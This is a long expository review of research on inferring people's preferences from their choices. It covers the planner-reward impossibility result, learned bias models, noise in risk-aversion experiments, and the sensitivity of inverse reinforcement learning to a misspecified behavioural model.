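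When the planner is unknown, observing Alice in new surroundings doesn't distinguish an Alice who likes tea from a reversed Alice, who dislikes tea and always works towards what she likes least. If the canteen runs out of tea and the first Alice would walk to the café across the road, the reversed Alice would walk there too. Maximising R and minimising −R require the same steps, however long the plan.

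The habit explanation also still fits the behaviour, but it needs a separate habit for each situation, including one for crossing the road. This starts to look contrived, so it is natural to prefer a simpler explanation.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program that contains the planner and the reward function needs only one more instruction, to run the planner on the reward, in order to produce the behaviour. So no pair that fits Alice can be much simpler than her behaviour itself. Conversely, anyone who has a program for her behaviour can turn it into a planner-reward pair by adding a few lines. They give three such pairs:

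- She does what π prescribes regardless of reward, and every reward is zero.
- She takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

These *degenerate* pairs fit Alice's behaviour perfectly, and their descriptions are at most a few lines longer than the shortest possible one, but they are useless for helping her. Under the first, nothing could make her better off. An assistant that acted on the second would keep her doing what she does now, mistakes included, and one that acted on the third would try to stop her from doing it.

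We can similarly alter the true pair of planner and reward function by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back before it starts. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer, but the new pair attributes to Alice the opposite of her real preferences.

This proves only that the wrong pairs are about as simple as any other. To conclude that a preference for simplicity would pick a wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, which they state as a conjecture. Their main reason is that the true pair must specify how far Alice falls short of her own interests in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair must include the size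 of that effect for each product, whereas under the first two degenerate pairs nobody ever makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is irrational, so part of the true pair's content can't come from behaviour.

These reasons are weaker than the proofs. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce Alice's behaviour. If her brain works out what to do from a list of wants, the shortest program for her behaviour may do the same. The habit pair would then have to contain that whole program plus the few extra lines, so simplicity would slightly favour the true pair.

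A small difference in program length could be enough to reject the habit pair. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so ten bits, hardly more than one typed character, change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. This helps less against the reversed pair, because which of the two explanations is shorter depends on the programming language. One language might record rewards as likes and another as dislikes, so the odds would depend on an arbitrary choice of notation.

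NeurIPS 2018 published its reviews of a draft. One reviewer made the related complaint that the "few lines" stand for a constant with no stated upper limit. The same reviewer found the authors' reply about the complexity of the true pair convincing, and considered the simplicity argument the paper's real contribution, since the first theorem followed easily from Everitt's. Another reviewer objected that a paper about human irrationality contained no evidence from humans.

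Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the behaviour alone. Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair makes one of the two trivial.

### What happens when a program learns the planner

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody could run the procedure that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Methods used in practice also restrict the planner from the start. The logit rule excludes the reversed Alice, so the theorem is no reason to fear that an ordinary preference model will infer that she hates tea. The theorem matters more for programs flexible enough to learn the planner from data.

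Shah, Gundotra and colleagues built such a program in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Simulated walkers moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of walker planned perfectly. Five others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and each of the six also came in a version with added random error. The program used a neural network as the planner and inferred the rewards from the walkers' behaviour. For each version, the researchers found the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it would collect.

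| How the program modelled the walker | Reward collected, average of 12 walkers | Reward collected, perfect walker | Moves predicted, perfect walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, trained first on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, started as a perfect planner and then adjusted | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, fixed as a planner with logit noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
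| Network, fixed as a perfect planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, learned together with the rewards from nothing | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation, assuming a near-perfect planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The version that learned both the planner and the rewards from scratch inferred worthless rewards, yet it was the best at predicting moves when the researchers rearranged the walls. Its planner and rewards together matched the walker's behaviour, but the rewards were not the walker's. The published figures give the same 2.6% for all twelve walkers, which is odd, but a variant that trained the planner and the rewards alternately did no better, at −3.9%. So this failure can happen in practice, at least in simulation, and good predictions do not reveal it.

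*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a joint model of preferences and decision errors to the choices of language-model personas whose intended preferences the researchers had set. The joint model predicts new choices better than either a model that assumes each persona acts optimally on its intended preferences or one that estimates preferences alone. Predictive accuracy like this is a common kind of evidence, but it supports using the model for prediction more strongly than it supports the model's division of the behaviour into preferences and errors.

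Shah and colleagues made their program work in two ways, each of which adds an assumption. One version learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the unknown rewards in 1,000 more. The other starts from a perfect planner and adjusts it, which amounts to assuming that people are nearly rational. Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. On average, both did better than a network that assumed either perfect planning or logit noise.

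The last row of the table makes this success less impressive. An exact calculation that ignored bias collected between 87% and 99% of the reward for each of the five biased walkers without random error, more than either learning method. It did far worse on some of the others, collecting only 9% for the walker with random error and no bias. In these grids, ignoring random error could lose much more of the reward than ignoring bias usually did. Shah and colleagues suggest that ignoring bias did little harm because a biased walker who takes a silly route may still end up at the best square, which reveals where it is.

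Known rewards are harder to find in life than in a simulation, but they do exist. The review of discrete choice describes a study that assumes professional tennis players want to win. Given this assumption, their serves reveal their beliefs about how each way of serving affects their chances. An analyst trying to find out what Alice wants can't start by assuming the answer. The analyst would have to learn her biases on tasks with an obvious goal and assume that she has the same ones when she chooses a drink or a room temperature. Shah and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, since people may have different habits of thought for different tasks. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, programs will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data.

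### Building in known biases

An analyst can build specific biases that psychologists have described into the model of choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a program that allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, under which the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. With a weight of 1/(1 + d) for a delay of d days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, while a *sophisticated* planner does and avoids temptation.

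In one example, a person eats twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which she reaches by a detour that avoids passing a donut shop. A program without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and attributes the detour to noise. A program that includes hyperbolic discounting gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, because someone who wants to eat there but can't resist donuts would have reason to take the detour. This probability also depends on the noise model, and rises if the program starts with a lower prior probability of heavy random noise.

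The researchers compared the program with people. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Their other experiments were more informative, and showed that what people inferred from a trip depended heavily on what they already knew. In one, 120 people saw a single trip after earlier trips that suggested a taste for the café, and were told that the walker knew the area. They rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 people saw a trip without that background, and they more often thought that the walker had a false belief, such as that a closed noodle shop was open, or simply liked one shop better. The program ranked the explanations similarly.

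Agreement with people is evidence that the program reasons as they do, but not that either is right. Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison as a priority for further work. Their method also assumes that its list of possible biases includes the right one. If it doesn't, the program will attribute the missing bias's effects to noise, to a different bias or to preference.

Even a well-established bias may be an artefact of the model fitted to people's choices. Psychologists often ask people to choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at unknown rates, and several studies have concluded that people learn more from results that please them or confirm their expectations. Godara (2025, *Bias or Optimality?*) fitted the standard learning model to an agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly and found both biases in the fit. A Bayesian learner changes its estimates less and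 less as evidence accumulates, so it switches between options less often. The standard model's learning rates are constant, so it can match this behaviour only by giving less weight to unwelcome results.

When the bias is known, it can make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a walker near a hole with rewards on the far side. A rational walker moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour does not show which one she prefers. An overoptimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers.

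### Testing a person instead of watching her

Much of the newest work is about whether an AI system can detect bias by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a version of the impossibility result for someone who learns from experience. Suppose Alice chooses daily between two cafés, which give her a good meal 80% and 60% of the time. If she misremembers half the good meals as bad, she will remember good meals only 40% and 30% of the time. She will then behave exactly like an unbiased customer who has the same initial beliefs and way of learning, but whose cafés really do have those lower rates.

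Suppose one café's meals are good 80% of the time and another's 60%, but a customer remembers only 20% of good meals as good, and 70% of bad meals as good. The cafés will seem to her to be good 30% and 40% of the time, so she will come to favour the worse one. Her choices will then match those of an unbiased customer for whom that café really is better. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated choice histories from each type of customer, and the classifiers identified the type correctly 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. An observer who also saw how good the meals were could tell the two types apart.

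Someone with confirmation bias who expects a good result tends to perceive a bad one as good. An observer can test for this by making the person's favourite option fail repeatedly. A biased person keeps going back to it after an unbiased one would have given it up. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types with high reliability. The test can't detect the forgetful Alice who remembers half her good meals as bad, and it remains an open question whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias.

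Biechy and colleagues consider so many failures far too disruptive for real use, and would prohibit fabricated outcomes. Their result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because its observer assumes that the person wants good results and is one of two known types. Without that assumption, the observer could not rule out that a customer who keeps returning to a terrible café enjoys bad food.

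### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Every successful method so far has relied on an assumption of this kind: that people want to win at tennis, that they are nearly rational, or that a long detour is a sign of temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* defines one as any assumption that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same behaviour. His example is the assumption that people are right when they say they regret something. If Alice takes coffee and says she wishes she had taken tea, then under this assumption taking the coffee was a mistake.

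Speaking is also behaviour, so the reversed Alice fits Alice's words too. This reversed Alice is glad of the coffee, and that is why she says she regrets it. Only the assumption that her words are accurate rules this out, and a follow-up, also called *Normative assumptions*, points out that people sometimes lie or mislead.

People nonetheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Hardly anyone thinks a person is expressing a deep value when her social security number affects what she will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that don't come from observation, and hope to find a minimal set that a program could use. But in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A program that adopted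 people's views about what counts as a mistake would have to choose whose views to adopt and at what point to adopt them.

Another approach is to look at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a bet from an opponent acting with great confidence. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he would probably win. These two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell which is right by seeing whether she was working from the cards or from his manner. But the observer would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, and deciding that requires interpretation too.

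*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes a fairly weak normative assumption, that a learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero. This excludes the reversed Alice, who would never improve, but it also excludes some people with ordinary biases. In one simulation by Biechy and colleagues, learners with confirmation bias often became stuck on an inferior option, and after 1,000 rounds they had lost 17 times as much as unbiased learners. An observer who assumed that the stuck learners were improving would have mistaken the inferior option for their favourite.

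## Experiments in which noise was mistaken for preference

Economists have measured people's attitudes to risk for decades, usually from their choices, so their experiments are a good place to see how much the noise model matters. A common tool is the *price list*, a page of about ten rows, each offering a safer gamble and a riskier one. The riskier gamble improves from row to row. Someone who makes no mistakes picks the safer gamble at first, switches at some row and never switches back, so the analyst can measure her attitude to risk by counting her safe picks. A *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about the average payoff, switches as soon as the riskier gamble pays more on average. A risk-averse person switches later, and a risk-seeking person earlier.

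### How errors change the count

Suppose a risk-neutral person should pick the safer gamble in 3 rows out of 10, and that she chooses wrongly 20% of the time, whatever the row. (A lapse rate of 40% would have this effect, since half of all random answers are right by luck.) She picks the safer gamble 80% of the time in the 3 rows where it is right, and 20% of the time in the other 7. Her average number of safe picks is therefore

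$$3 \times 0.8 + 7 \times 0.2 = 3.8$$

An analyst who ignores errors will call her risk averse. If the experimenter had used amounts for which the right number of safe picks was 7, she would make 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.2 on average, and the same analyst would call her risk seeking.

Suppose a person makes ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and would pick the safer one three times if she made no errors. If she picks the wrong gamble 20% of the time, whichever one she prefers, she will pick the safer one 3.8 times on average. The count rises because she has seven chances to pick the safer gamble by mistake and only three to pick the riskier one. In general, if the correct count is k and the error rate is m, the average count is k + m(10 − 2k), so errors pull it towards 5 from either side. Testing more people doesn't correct this, because a larger sample only measures the 3.8 more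 precisely.

### Are less able people more cautious?

Several experiments with price lists had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse. The participants included a representative sample of Germans, high-school graduates in Chile and trainee truckers. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that less able people merely made more mistakes, which looked like risk aversion on the lists used.

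To find out, they designed two ten-row lists. According to the 2013 working paper, the safer gamble in the first list was an even chance of 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the riskier one was an even chance of 5 crowns or an amount that rose from 60 to 220. In the second list, the safer gamble paid 25 or 45, and the riskier one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 40 to 215. Assuming that the utility of an amount x is x<sup>α</sup>, as in the earlier examples, the participants' average α was about 0.75, which is mildly risk averse. The table shows how errors would affect such a person.

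| Safe picks out of ten | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral person, no errors | 2 | 5 |
| Person with α = 0.75, no errors | 3 | 6 |
| Person with α = 0.75, 20% of choices wrong | 3.8 | 5.6 |

Errors make a person look more cautious than she is on the first list and less cautious than she is on the second. If less able people differ from others only in making more errors, they should make more safe choices than others on the first list and fewer on the second. If they instead dislike risk more, they should make more safe choices on both.

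Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of Danes aged 18 to 80, of whom about 11% took part online. A total of 2,334 people completed the first experiment in 2008, and 1,396 of them completed the second a year later. The researchers measured cognitive ability by how many of 20 symbol puzzles a person solved in ten minutes. They left out anyone who picked the same side in every row.

Andersson and colleagues found a correlation between ability and safe picks of −0.073 on the first list, among 1,756 people, and +0.114 on the second, among 1,142 people. Among the 905 who took part in both and switched at least once in each, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. These correlations are weak, and ability alone explained about 1% of the variation in safe picks. But a change of sign among the same people, with the same test scores, is hard to reconcile with a stable link between ability and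 risk aversion.

Some people may switch near the middle of any list, whatever the amounts. If less able people did this more often, the correlation would also change sign. This error would be systematic rather than random, but just as misleading about their preferences.

The researchers then fitted a probit model to all 27,920 choices of the people who completed both experiments. They used *contextual utility*, in which the noise scale is proportional to the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in each question. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy in this sense, each extra puzzle solved was associated with a 0.008 higher α, with a standard error of 0.005. When they let the noise depend on ability, age and other characteristics, the estimate fell to 0.004, with a standard error of 0.004, while the noise itself clearly decreased with ability. The first estimate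 was already borderline, so its loss of significance is weaker evidence than the change of sign between the lists. The second estimate is still compatible with a modest link between ability and risk aversion.

Some links between personality and risk aversion remained after allowing for noise. People who scored high on agreeableness or openness were more risk averse in both versions of the model, and extraverts were less risk averse.

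Older people made noisier choices, and they turned out to be slightly less risk averse than the young only when the model allowed for that noise.

Some earlier results fit the same explanation. On the one list where errors would make people look more willing to take risks, the less able trainee truckers did take more risk. That list involved losses, however, which may explain the result instead. A 2010 study by Sousa used six lists, three that biased estimates of risk-taking upward and three that biased them downward, and found no relationship between ability and risk-taking.

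People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If this is because they dislike risk, there is little reason to persuade them to invest, but if they stay out of the market by mistake, clearer financial products might leave them better off.

### Tastes that fluctuate

In the Danish experiment, a person had one attitude to risk and made errors in acting on it. Her attitude may also vary from moment to moment. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call this variation *preference noise* and errors in acting on a preference *response noise*. They argue that people have both. The usual models predict that people will choose plainly worse gambles much more often than they do if there is only response noise, and never if there is only preference noise.

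Variation in α and response noise can together mislead even when each is symmetric. Suppose Alice chooses between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10. Her α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4, so she prefers the sure $5 on 60% of occasions. She then chooses by the logit rule with β = 1. Bhatia and Loomes calculate that she takes the gamble more than half the time because, as before, raising α stretches the utility scale. At α = 0.4 she prefers the sure $5 by only 0.65 in utility, and response noise makes her gamble 34% of the time. At α = 1.4 she prefers the gamble by 3.04 and takes it 95% of the time.

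This result depends on response noise staying the same size when α changes. If α varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so that Alice is risk neutral on average, she takes the gamble 58% of the time with constant response noise. Under contextual utility, with noise of the same size at α = 1, she takes it only 48% of the time. An analyst therefore can't tell even the direction of the distortion without knowing how large each kind of noise is and how the two interact.

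Similar reasoning applies to a classic argument against expected utility theory. People tend to prefer a 1% chance of $10 to a sure 10 cents, but a sure $9.90 to a 99% chance of $10. The usual explanation, from prospect theory, is that they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Bhatia and Loomes simulate someone whose weighting of probabilities varies around the correct one. She can treat the 1% chance as if it were as much as 12%, but not as less than zero. Because of this asymmetry, she usually takes the gamble. She usually takes the sure $9.90 for the same reason, since she can treat a 99% chance as 90% but not as more than 100%.

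The same simulated person also shows the *common ratio effect*. She usually chooses a sure $8 over an 80% chance of $10, but a 20% chance of $10 over a 25% chance of $8. Expected utility theory rules out this reversal in preference, because the second pair only divides both chances of winning by four. An experimenter who looked at her most frequent choices would reject the theory, although her central preferences conform to it. In a reanalysis by Buschena and Zilberman (2000), alternatives to expected utility lost their advantage once the noise could vary, which suggests that experimenters could make the same mistake with real choices.

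Comparisons between groups are equally vulnerable to this error. Suppose a man takes the $10 gamble 53% of the time and a woman takes it 47% of the time. If his tastes fluctuate as Alice's do and the woman's are constant, his central α is about 0.9 and hers is about 0.95, so he is more risk averse than she is even though he takes the gamble more often.

Bhatia and Loomes used simulated choices, so their results show that noise can be mistaken for preference, but not how often this happens with real people. A model with both kinds of noise recovered the right preferences from these choices. A model with response noise alone made risk-neutral simulated people look risk averse and very cautious ones look less cautious than they were. But Bhatia and Loomes had built the correct form of noise into the better model, and they concede that nobody can yet identify that form from choices alone.

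### Blurred amounts

The models so far treat risk aversion and noise as separate, though an analyst may confuse them. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose that noise causes the apparent risk aversion. In their model, the chooser wants only to maximise her money, but she judges amounts by a rough impression, as she might judge the number of dots in a picture without counting them.

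Suppose an amount X leaves Alice with an impression r, equal to log X plus a normal error with standard deviation ν. She also knows from experience which amounts are common, and the logarithms of those amounts have standard deviation s. Her best estimate combines the two, by moving her impression towards a typical amount. It is proportional to e<sup>wr</sup>, where

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\nu^2}$$

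If she sees amounts perfectly, w is 1. As her impressions get blurrier, w shrinks and her estimates respond less to the true amount.

Now offer her a sure amount C or a chance p of winning X. She takes the gamble when p times her estimate of X exceeds her estimate of C. Taking logarithms, this means that her impression of X must exceed her impression of C by more than log(1/p)/w. The difference between the impressions is normal, with mean log(X/C) and standard deviation √2 ν, so

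$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log(X/C)-\log(1/p)/w}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right)$$

If the chooser perceived amounts perfectly, she would gamble whenever the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, X/C, exceeded 1/p, the ratio for a fair bet when the chance of winning is p. Because her perception is imprecise, she underestimates the large prize relative to the smaller sure amount, so X/C must be higher than 1/p before she accepts half the time.

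Khaw and colleagues apply the formula to a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly asked people to pay 5 cents for an even chance of a larger sum. One participant accepted about half the time when the prize was 10.7 cents, although 10 cents would have made the bet fair. With ν = 0.07 and s = 0.26, the formula predicts that she would accept half the time at 10.5 cents. It also predicts that she would refuse a prize of 10.3 cents 58% of the time, even though she would gain on average by accepting. An assistant should respect these refusals if she dislikes risk, but take the bet for her if she only misjudges amounts.

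We can't tell from her choices in such questions which is true, because exactly the same formula would describe someone who sees every amount perfectly but has utility x<sup>w</sup> and makes normally distributed errors on the logarithm of expected utility. Other evidence favours blurred perception. A replication by Garcia and colleagues found that people with less precise impressions of number, on a separate measure, chose more randomly and were more risk averse. In other experiments, people became more risk averse when they had to keep more in mind, which a fixed taste for safety would not predict.

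Khaw and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 20 Columbia University students each made several hundred choices between a sure amount and a gamble. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble offered a 58% chance of winning between one and four times as much. They avoided round numbers to discourage exact arithmetic. Their theory predicts that choices depend only on the ratio of the possible prize to the sure amount, whereas under expected utility with a smooth utility function, risk aversion should fade as the stakes shrink.

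The students' choices mostly followed the ratio, though those for the largest sure amount deviated somewhat. When the researchers fitted each student separately, a model with a single curve for all six sure amounts predicted new choices far better than one with a separate curve for each amount. This supports the idea that people respond to ratios, but a utility function of the form x<sup>w</sup> would also make choices depend only on the ratio.

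The theory seems to conflict with the Danish results, since it implies that noisier people should look more risk averse on any list. This may be because the Danish participants chose between two gambles, rather than between a gamble and a sure amount, and saw their choices in a systematic order. Khaw and colleagues deliberately avoided such an order because it encourages people to be consistent. The Danish estimates also don't rule out a small effect in the predicted direction.

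### Choices against stated values

Researchers also measure attitudes to risk by asking people what a gamble is worth to them. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that the answers often contradict people's choices. In a typical experiment, people choose between a high chance of a moderate prize and a low chance of a large one, then put a price on each. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and far fewer do the opposite. Some psychologists conclude from these *preference reversals* that people lack stable preferences and form new ones for each question.

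O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that stable preferences can produce the same pattern if choices and valuations are not equally noisy. Suppose an even chance of $40 is really worth $16 to Alice. When she states its value, her error has a standard deviation of $4. When she chooses between the gamble and a sure $14, she acts as if the gamble were worth $16 plus an error with a standard deviation of $8. She will state a value below $14 in 31% of cases, but choose the sure $14 in 40%. She looks more risk averse when she chooses, although her preference hasn't changed.

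Comparing the two percentages is therefore a poor test of stability. O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a more lenient test, which checks only whether both percentages fall on the same side of 50%. If Alice's errors are symmetric, the percentages must do so, because she will favour the option she really prefers more than half the time in both tasks. They prove that this also holds for a whole population if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average and are unrelated to noise.

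They applied both tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and to 424 newer ones in which the same people made choices and stated values.

| Share of experiments | 323 earlier | 424 newer |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option more popular in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| The two percentages differ significantly | 67% | 55% |
| The two percentages fall on opposite sides of 50% | 45% | 23% |
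| They do so by a statistically significant margin | 20% | 12% |

The usual test thus rejects stable preferences in most experiments, while under the lenient test 80% of the earlier experiments and 88% of the newer ones are compatible with stable preferences. If the researchers assume only that each person's errors are symmetric, they can reject stability in 3% of the earlier experiments and none of the newer ones. But these tests are easy to pass, since even the same-side rule allows half of all possible pairs of percentages.

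### Why a richer test gave a different answer

The newer data link each person's choices to her own valuations, which allows a more demanding test. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the 424 experiments into 84 groupings. Within a grouping, people valued the same gamble but faced four or six different amounts when they chose. The researchers assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed, then estimated the gamble's average value separately from choices and from valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of groupings with one estimation method and in 82% with another.

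The same data can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose people value a gamble at $30 on average when asked to state its value, but their choices imply an average of only $25. Preferences and errors together have a standard deviation of $13 in valuations and $24 in choices, close to the typical estimates. If the sure amount is $20, 22% of people state a value below it and 42% choose it. Both figures are under half, so the experiment passes the lenient test despite the $5 discrepancy.

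The percentages can fall on opposite sides of 50% only if the sure amount is between $25 and $30. At $27, 41% state a value below $27 and 53% choose the sure amount. Distinguishing 53% from 50% would take about 600 participants, but the average newer experiment had 161. The richer test combines several sure amounts and has an average of 815 people per grouping, so it can detect the discrepancy directly.

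The disagreement comes mainly from its extra information, not its stronger assumptions. Even if everything is normally distributed, stable preferences imply only that the two percentages fall on the same side of 50%, so assuming this would not make the lenient test stricter.

Some rejections may reflect a wrong noise model rather than unstable preferences, because the stated values were not symmetric. The typical person's valuation was $2.77 above the average for her grouping. The discrepancies also don't support the old belief that people are more cautious when they choose. Choices implied more risk aversion in about half of the groupings and less in the other half. They implied more when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and less when the gamble had three outcomes. When people compared two gambles, the direction was not consistent.

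Errors that push choices and valuations in different directions could also explain the rejections. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) extend their theory of imprecisely perceived amounts to both tasks, and predict that risk attitudes should depend more on the stakes when people state a value than when they choose. Someone with stable preferences could then give different answers on average in the two tasks, and researchers using a test that assumes unbiased errors would wrongly conclude that her preferences had changed.

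## How far a wrong model of the chooser distorts a learned reward

In the experiments on gambles, one choice did not affect the options in the next. But when Alice drives home or runs her heating through a winter day, each action changes what she can do next. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from such sequences of actions, called *demonstrations*. The observer has to assume a rule connecting her rewards to her actions, and no simple rule describes a person exactly. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct rule leads to a nearly correct reward function.

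### A noise model for sequences

In the standard setting, a *transition function* τ gives the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and Alice then collects a reward R(s, a, s′). She multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step that she has to wait for it. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts perfectly afterwards. The logit rule for sequences, usually called Boltzmann rationality, is then

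$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

Two other rules are common. Under the *optimality* model, the chooser never errs. Under *causal entropy maximisation*, she maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, weighted by α. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with someone who takes a direct train although a route with several changes would be slightly faster. The direct train makes sense if the traveller sometimes misses connections.

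Skalse and Abate call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a *behavioural model*. It does the same job as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Suppose Alice's true reward function is R* and she acts by rule g, so that an observer with unlimited data sees the policy g(R*). He assumes rule f, and settles on a reward function R<sub>h</sub> for which f(R<sub>h</sub>) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

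- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. Whatever Alice wants, the observer's answer is then within ε of the truth.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the observer would do as well if his model were right.
- Rule f can produce every policy that g can produce, so Alice never does anything that the observer thinks impossible.
- The rules f and g differ.

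### When two reward functions are close

The definition needs a measure of distance between reward functions, and the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers works badly. Multiplying every reward by 100 gives a reward function that is far from the original but has the same preferences. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

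In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The second shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. The third, *potential shaping*, moves reward earlier or later by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state.

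Their distance ignores all three. For each reward function R, it takes the smallest version that shifting and shaping can produce, and scales that to length one. If S(R) is the result, the distance is

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert S(R_1)-S(R_2)\rVert$$

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if their rankings of policies agree completely and 1 if the rankings are exact opposites. If the distance is small, an assistant that optimises the wrong reward function is guaranteed to lose only a small share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as typical of unrelated reward functions. But by their formula, reward functions at right angles are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

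### Which mistakes are harmless

One of their theorems covers every model that gives the same policy only to reward functions at distance zero, as the logit and causal-entropy models do. Such a model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g exactly when g differs from f and

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad\text{with}\quad d(R,\,t(R)) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } R$$

for some transformation t of reward functions. In other words, Alice may err in any way that makes her look like someone who fits the observer's model perfectly and has slightly different wants.

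This doesn't show which human errors have that form. The 2023 paper gives more concrete answers for the case where the observer wants no loss at all. The table applies them to an observer who assumes the logit rule.

| What the observer gets wrong | Is he sure to learn which policies are best? | Is he sure to learn the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The shape of the noise, if her best actions are always her most frequent ones | Yes | No |
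| Her discount factor | No | No |
| Her beliefs about what her actions lead to | No | No |

The second row also requires that Alice take every action at least occasionally. It covers probit noise and many other curves, so an observer who only wants to find the best policy doesn't need to know the exact form of her random errors. If he wants the full ranking, he can be wrong only about β. The causal-entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong α, and the optimality model tolerates no mistakes.

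A wrong β is harmless because, as with Alice's choices between temperatures, it changes only the unit of the inferred rewards.

### Why a small error about discounting can matter

For the last two rows, the later paper proves a stronger result. It applies to any model whose policy stays the same after potential shaping, which includes all three standard models. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ at all, the model with γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with the same model at γ₂, for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and for every discount factor used to measure the distance. Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding theorem for transition functions, with the same limit of 0.5.

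Suppose Alice can stay in, which is worth 0, or go out, which brings one reward tonight and another tomorrow morning. Her true rewards are 1 for the evening and 0 for the morning, and her discount factor is 0.9. An observer assumes it is 0.89. From how often she goes out, he correctly infers that going out is worth 1 to her. But rewards of 891 for the evening and −1,000 for the morning would explain her choices equally well, because 891 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 1. At her true discount factor, those rewards would make going out worth 891 − 900 = −9. An assistant that adopted them and planned with the correct 0.9 would keep her at home.

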